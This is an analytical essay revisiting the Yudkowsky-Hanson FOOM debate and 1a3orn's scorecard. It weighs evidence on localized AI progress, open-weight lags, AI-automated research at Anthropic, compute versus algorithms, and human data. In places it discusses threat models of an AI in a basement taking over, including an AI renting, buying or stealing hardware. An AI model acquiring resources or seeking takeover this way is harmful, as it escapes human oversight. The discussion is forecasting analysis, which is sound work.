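Yudkowsky argued that improvements would stay local because of a similar barrier. In his view, an AI can modify its own source code much more easily than it can sell the change to another AI that runs on different code. He softened this a little in 2011, when he noted that chess programs had benefited from shared techniques.

1a3orn thought Hanson was entirely right that AI advances are shared. A better transformer would help with speech recognition, language and images, and researchers could build on each other's work so easily that many people who worried about AI wanted them to keep it secret.

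A commenter objected that 1a3orn had misread the metaphor. In a neural network, the program that does the thinking is the weights, and training is a search for good ones. A change to one language model's weights that makes it reason better is almost useless to another model, whose weights mean different things. Yudkowsky's prediction looks accurate on this reading.

His essay fits 1a3orn's reading better. He tied the prediction to AI projects having "completely incommensurable architectures", and that condition ended when the field settled on the transformer. He also granted that AIs might profitably sell a new general algorithm, though in 2008 he saw few algorithms that many projects had adopted. He thought that AIs able to understand and install such algorithms could already do AI theory themselves.

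AI systems that help with AI research today also produce things that people can copy, such as code and experimental results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Hiding such information is worthwhile only if it would help those developers. Hanson was right that improvements can spread between projects, but a company that keeps them secret can still keep a lead for a while.

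### Gradual progress and AI that does AI research

The length of that lead is now measurable, at least for models the public can use. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the best proprietary models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. For each open model, he found when a proprietary model first reached the same score on an index of many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship releases were also roughly two to six months behind.

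Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average since January 2026 at four months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer gap in computer security. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months when the test questions were public and eight to ten months when they were private. The private tests are probably the better guide because developers can't train on them.

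Even ten months is a short lead by Hanson's standards, and a foom would have left everyone else much further behind. But Raschka warned that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A lead in months also represents a larger gap in ability as progress speeds up. If the leader's pace doubles and its rivals stay three months behind, that gap doubles.

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that the smooth progress so far was never the main issue. They expected the sudden change to come once AI could do AI research. The Foom book supports them on this, since Yudkowsky asked in it what would happen to the growth of computing power once computers were doing the research, and answered that the doubling time would not merely get shorter. Some defenders do admit that the smoothness has mildly surprised them.

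That stage is no longer remote. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI itself performs. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported Anthropic's estimate that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

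The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role on a scale from no AI to full autonomy. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the measured work, but did none of it fully autonomously. The estimate depends on Claude models judging Claude's own contribution, so the jump since February is more informative than the exact percentage.

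METR had better access than most outsiders, with about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier (*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR's researchers believed that much of the speedup came from AI, but METR also said that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld had several plausible interpretations.

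A doubling over a year is far slower than a foom, but people still do part of the work, and that part may be limiting the overall speed. Suppose AI instantly did the tasks that used to take up a share f of research time, while people did the rest at their old speed. Research would then go 1/(1 − f) times faster, which is 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%, and the speedup would grow without limit as f approached 100%. A steady rise in automation could therefore produce a sudden acceleration near the end. But many experiments take weeks on scarce chips however clever the researcher is, so f may never get close to 100%.

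Acceleration alone would not vindicate Yudkowsky either, because Hanson also expected it and doubted only that one project would pull away from the others. In November 2026 the top two models on Epoch AI's capability index were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that neither model met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees when Epoch tried them on real tasks from its work. Claude had taken on far more of Anthropic's research since February, yet one of the top two models still came from a rival.

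## The June 2023 scorecard: compute, human data and the number of insights

Hanson's lead on 1a3orn's scorecard depends on compute, about which the two men had disagreed sharply. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's rough estimate, from page 257 of the Foom book, that a desktop computer from 2008 could probably run a mind about as smart as a human's, and "maybe even a desktop computer from 1996" could. He thought a superintelligence could design such a mind to run on something substantially smaller. Human brains are four times as big as chimpanzee brains, but he thought we could learn very little from this because most of the differences were almost certainly algorithmic. But he allowed that a large agency might build the first advanced AI on huge amounts of hardware.

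Compute matters for foom because an AI in a basement could rewrite its own code overnight, but would have to rent, buy or steal more hardware. That takes longer, and people are more likely to notice.

Hanson said less about the subject. On page 497 he wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", and that new architecture deserved little credit for recent successes. He expected superintelligences to get their abilities mainly from vast amounts of content and compute.

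### AlexNet and the 2008 desktop

1a3orn's main evidence for Hanson was AlexNet, a neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012 and set off the deep learning boom. Its error rate was 15.3%, more than ten percentage points below the runner-up's. AlexNet's designers hadn't invented its main ingredients, but they wrote their code for GPUs, graphics chips that do many simple calculations at once, which let them train a far bigger network in about a week. From 2012 to 2020 the compute in large training runs doubled about every six months, and 1a3orn thought the extra compute was nearly always key to the better results. Even Keen Technologies, a frugal startup by 2023 standards, needed equipment that would have been the world's most powerful supercomputer in 2008.

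AlexNet fits Hanson's line about old methods very well, but the rest of his passage less well. He also credited recent successes to combining many different small contributions, as IBM had done in its quiz-playing program Watson, whereas AlexNet was one network that learned the whole task from examples.

One of Yudkowsky's defenders in the comments imagined sending researchers in 2008 either 2023's best GPUs or the important papers. The commenter thought researchers with the GPUs would still need many years to reach GPT-3, because thinking of experiments, programming them and analyzing the results takes longer than waiting for training to finish. The commenter expected the papers to help them progress quickly, and thought that with the recipe for a small GPT model, they could have it working within a year. 1a3orn agreed that the paper introducing the transformer would probably be the better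 gift, but asked what important method had ever worked without a lot of compute.

The thought experiment is a good argument that ideas were scarce in 2008, but it doesn't support the desktop estimate. In the commenter's version, the researchers have to join many GPUs into a supercomputer or order custom chips, and a small team in a basement couldn't do either without a rich backer.

The same commenter doubted that the growth of compute would have surprised Yudkowsky at all, since anyone in 2008 knew that a bigger computer would let a chess program search a move or two deeper. The commenter also expected that if Hanson had been right, whoever could spend the most on GPUs, including governments, would control the best models. In 2023 any technology company with the right researchers could usually find enough money to come close. Governments still haven't used their money to take the lead, but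 a leading company now needs far more money than it did in 2023.

Another commenter pointed out that training a model takes much more compute than running it. By 2023 people were running language models on laptops, which seemed to slightly favor Yudkowsky because it suggested that thinking takes little compute once somebody has found the right weights. 1a3orn replied that the version of LLaMA that fits on a laptop was much worse than the largest LLaMA, which was much worse than GPT-4, and that the small models couldn't keep learning in any lasting way. 1a3orn didn't see how a fixed, less-than-human mind on a 2023 laptop could excuse a prediction about a human-level mind, presumably one that learns, on a 2008 desktop.

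Small models have improved a lot since then, so the first half of 1a3orn's reply is weaker now. But developers often improve small models by training them on a large model's answers, as DeepSeek did with R1, and somebody still has to pay for the large model.

Yudkowsky could also say that nobody has yet found the program that would run on a 2008 desktop. He told Ngo in 2021 that AI used so much compute because of "cognitive limitations of the researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science." That may be true, and no amount of spending on GPUs could refute it. But 1a3orn's surprise test is about what actual programmers will do, and a prediction about the best possible programmer is little help there. 1a3orn also suspected that Yudkowsky had partly changed his mind, because he now wanted an international ban on huge GPU clusters. If algorithms were the key, such a ban would mainly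 push researchers to find better ones.

### How much of the progress came from algorithms

The commenters also compared the contributions of algorithms and compute. One believed that algorithmic progress was outpacing the growth of compute "by quite a bit". Another replied that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2020, by OpenAI's measure. The price of compute had probably fallen by less over that period, but the compute used per training run had grown more than 10,000-fold because developers were spending so much more on each run.

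The two gains multiply, so together they gave developers the equivalent of at least 44 × 10,000 = 440,000 times as much compute. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal multiples, algorithms account for log(44)/log(440,000), or about 29%, of the combined gain, and compute accounts for the other 71%. If the price of compute fell less than 44-fold, spending per run must have risen by a factor of more than 10,000/44, or about 230.

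Even 29% may be too high. One commenter called it "ridiculous" to treat the factor of 44 as a general gain in efficiency, because it counts only the arithmetic needed for one result and doesn't translate directly into shorter running times. The commenter compared it to compressing the same image with a different program each year and calling the smaller files progress in software, when better compressors had been available from the start.

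Other estimates were more favorable to Yudkowsky. For computer vision, one commenter estimated that algorithms improved between 1.3-fold and tenfold a year (0.1 to 1.0 orders of magnitude), while compute grew fourfold (0.6 orders of magnitude). The person who had said algorithms were well ahead accepted that this was true only at the top of the range. Another estimate attributed about 45% of the improvement in image classification to algorithms. A later commenter concluded that even the models most favorable to Yudkowsky usually gave an even split between algorithms and compute, which would still have surprised someone who expected algorithms to dominate.

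A more recent paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), supports a larger role for algorithms. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, whereas a 44-fold gain over eight years is about 1.6-fold a year, though the two estimates measure different things. At sixfold a year, developers need a tenth as much compute for the same performance after about 15 months. In 2023 a commenter asked whether matching an older model with a tenth of the training compute wouldn't be "a pretty big win for Eliezer".

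Compute per training run grew about fourfold a year from 2012 to 2020. If it had kept to that pace while algorithms improved sixfold, algorithms would account for log(6)/log(24), or about 56%, of the combined gain by the same calculation.

On those numbers, better algorithms contribute more to progress than extra hardware, as Yudkowsky expected, but only slightly more. In the scorecard, 1a3orn asked whether they matter *much* more, so the estimate weakens the verdict for Hanson but doesn't overturn it. Hanson's remark about running old methods more vigorously fits 2012 to 2020 better than the years since.

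AI can still need a lot of compute even when algorithms improve quickly. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would have taken a 2008 desktop doing 100 billion operations a second about six million years. One commenter also noted that experiments are a big part of progress in software. Experiments use compute, which weakens the basement scenario, because an AI with little hardware would be slow to discover the improvements that were supposed to make hardware unnecessary. It would also need chips to run copies of itself.

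Hanson therefore keeps the point on whether large amounts of compute are necessary, a question that matters more for a takeover from a basement. But the newer evidence makes rapid growth at a large company more plausible. One commenter noted that hardware always takes time to arrive, while a company can use a better algorithm on the chips it already has.

### Human data

1a3orn did not decide whether human content matters little compared with the right architecture, because AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4 supported opposite answers. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games. Developers trained GPT-4 and similar models on a large share of everything people have written, and had to work out how much of the training data should be computer code, scientific papers or text in other languages. Google's paper on PaLM 2, another language model of the time, listed 18 people for work on data, more than for architecture.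 1a3orn would give Hanson a fraction of a point if language models mattered more for future general intelligence than AlphaGo Zero did, but was unsure whether they would. The leading general systems of 2026 were developed from those language models, so the condition has been met so far, which favors Hanson.

1a3orn also mentioned the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, which are more like the real world than Go because players lack full information and chance plays a part. 1a3orn said that neither DeepMind's StarCraft program nor OpenAI's Dota program could train without starting from human data. This appears to be wrong about Dota, since OpenAI's 2019 paper on the system, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes training by self-play. The Dota result slightly favors Yudkowsky because it extends what AlphaGo Zero did to a much messier game.

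One commenter would have scored the whole question in Hanson's favor, because the systems behind the excitement in 2023 relied very heavily on imitating human experts and mostly didn't produce new knowledge. Game-playing programs were the exception, but the commenter thought this was already largely known by the time of the debate.

Another reader objected that this wasn't the kind of content Hanson had in mind. Hanson had admired Cyc, and the reader thought his view implied that deep learning couldn't work because each skill would need its own engineering. 1a3orn replied that this already counted against Hanson in the verdict on Cyc, but agreed that Yudkowsky might deserve another point for it.

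The disputed passage, which *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reproduces, includes more than Lenat's point that AIs know too little to learn quickly. It also gives his conclusion that people must enter knowledge by hand until a system can read and learn for itself, which Hanson called a reasonable view. Language models support Lenat's point about knowledge, but they learned to read from raw text, which refutes his claim that people must first enter knowledge by hand.

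The argument about imitation is now out of date. Developers still start by training a model on human text, but then have it attempt problems whose answers a program can check, and adjust its weights to make successful attempts more likely. This reinforcement learning resembles AlphaGo Zero's training in that the model can find methods no person has shown it. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, including the hardest. Nobody had shown it those proofs, although the problem setters already knew solutions.

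But DeepMind built AlphaProof on a language model that had already learned from human text, while AlphaGo Zero started from nothing. In mathematics, as in Go, a computer can also check exactly whether each attempt succeeded, but most work in the economy has no such check.

Hanson had argued that ordinary people would outcompete people with better-designed brains who lived alone in a forest, because ordinary people can draw on civilization. Modern AI systems can draw on it too, since their developers start by training them on much of its writing. The AI that Yudkowsky imagined in a basement also read the internet, so his argument never required an AI that could do without human knowledge altogether. The evidence favors Hanson on whether AI needs that knowledge, and Yudkowsky on how quickly AI can absorb it and, in some fields, go beyond it.

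### Few insights or many

The number of insights matters because it affects how far one project can get ahead. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on this early in the debate. Hanson listed factors that widen the gap between the best competitor and the rest, including "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones, and Yudkowsky accepted the whole list. They disagreed about how lumpy AI would be. Yudkowsky guessed that AI needed about ten more insights (page 445), but allowed that one or two important ones might be enough. Hanson expected thousands of small insights and a few large ones (page 10).

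1a3orn leaned toward Hanson. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said in an interview that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things, which matched 1a3orn's own impression of the field. Aircraft had developed in the same way, with no single moment when they became useful.

A commenter found this confused, arguing that the transformer was a very simple idea and that GPT-4 seemed to differ from GPT-3 mainly in having much more compute, plus the engineering needed to use it. The commenter added that the first system to reach a new level is often full of awkward fixes that later developers remove, and so was willing to bet that within two to three years somebody would match GPT-4's performance and efficiency with extremely simple code and at most two new insights.

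Another reader set up a prediction market on the claim, with a deadline before 2026, but a judge would have a lot of discretion over what counts as "simple". The part about performance is easier to check. DeepSeek's R1 was already well ahead of GPT-4 at mathematics in January 2025. But we can't infer from a high score how many insights went into the system, and the count depends on whether each adjustment to the training data qualifies as an insight.

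In reply, 1a3orn separated several possible claims. The evidence favors Hanson on the claim that many people in different places and years will each contribute improvements. It favors Yudkowsky on the claim that the finished AI will have an elegant design, although 1a3orn was unhappy with the word "elegant". Both claims can be true of the same AI. Steering a rocket takes only a few insights, yet rockets are complicated. Similarly, a language model has a simple basic design, but its developers rely on many small discoveries about data, chips and training.

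Yudkowsky later claimed credit for predicting that simple designs would generalize well, too. He told Ngo he had pointed out to Hanson that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and can design cars anyway. 1a3orn searched the Foom book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and didn't find the argument. The book leaves out some of the discussion under the original posts, so Yudkowsky may have made the argument there or somewhere else. But the book alone isn't enough to credit him with a clear prediction.

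1a3orn did find a related claim by Yudkowsky, that an AI couldn't easily match humans at something like biological research unless it had a whole mind that could also learn many other jobs. This is a prediction about how broad the AI's abilities would be, not how simple its design would be. In 2023 1a3orn thought there was little good evidence on it because AI couldn't yet make long-range plans. Evidence since then favors Yudkowsky, because the Claude models that now do much of Anthropic's research work are general ones that can also do many other jobs.

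### The split verdict

The commenter who would have given human content to Hanson thought Yudkowsky was basically right about timelines and general architectures, and Hanson about compute, investment and large projects. In each case, the commenter thought the other man was "clearly super wrong". Another commenter reread parts of the debate and still thought Yudkowsky came off better. This commenter thought Yudkowsky had been wrong to dismiss large, crude neural networks but that most of his other arguments could be repaired, and didn't know how to defend Hanson's position well.

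The split verdict has held up better than the second commenter's. Hanson's views on investment and large projects need no revision, and they bear directly on whether a small team could take over the world. The split verdict is weakest where it credits Yudkowsky for short timelines. In the Foom book he said he didn't know which decade AI would arrive in, and Hanson's guess of two to six decades for brain emulation wasn't obviously slower. Hanson looks much worse on timing if his later forecast of about 300 years counts, but 1a3orn scored only the book.
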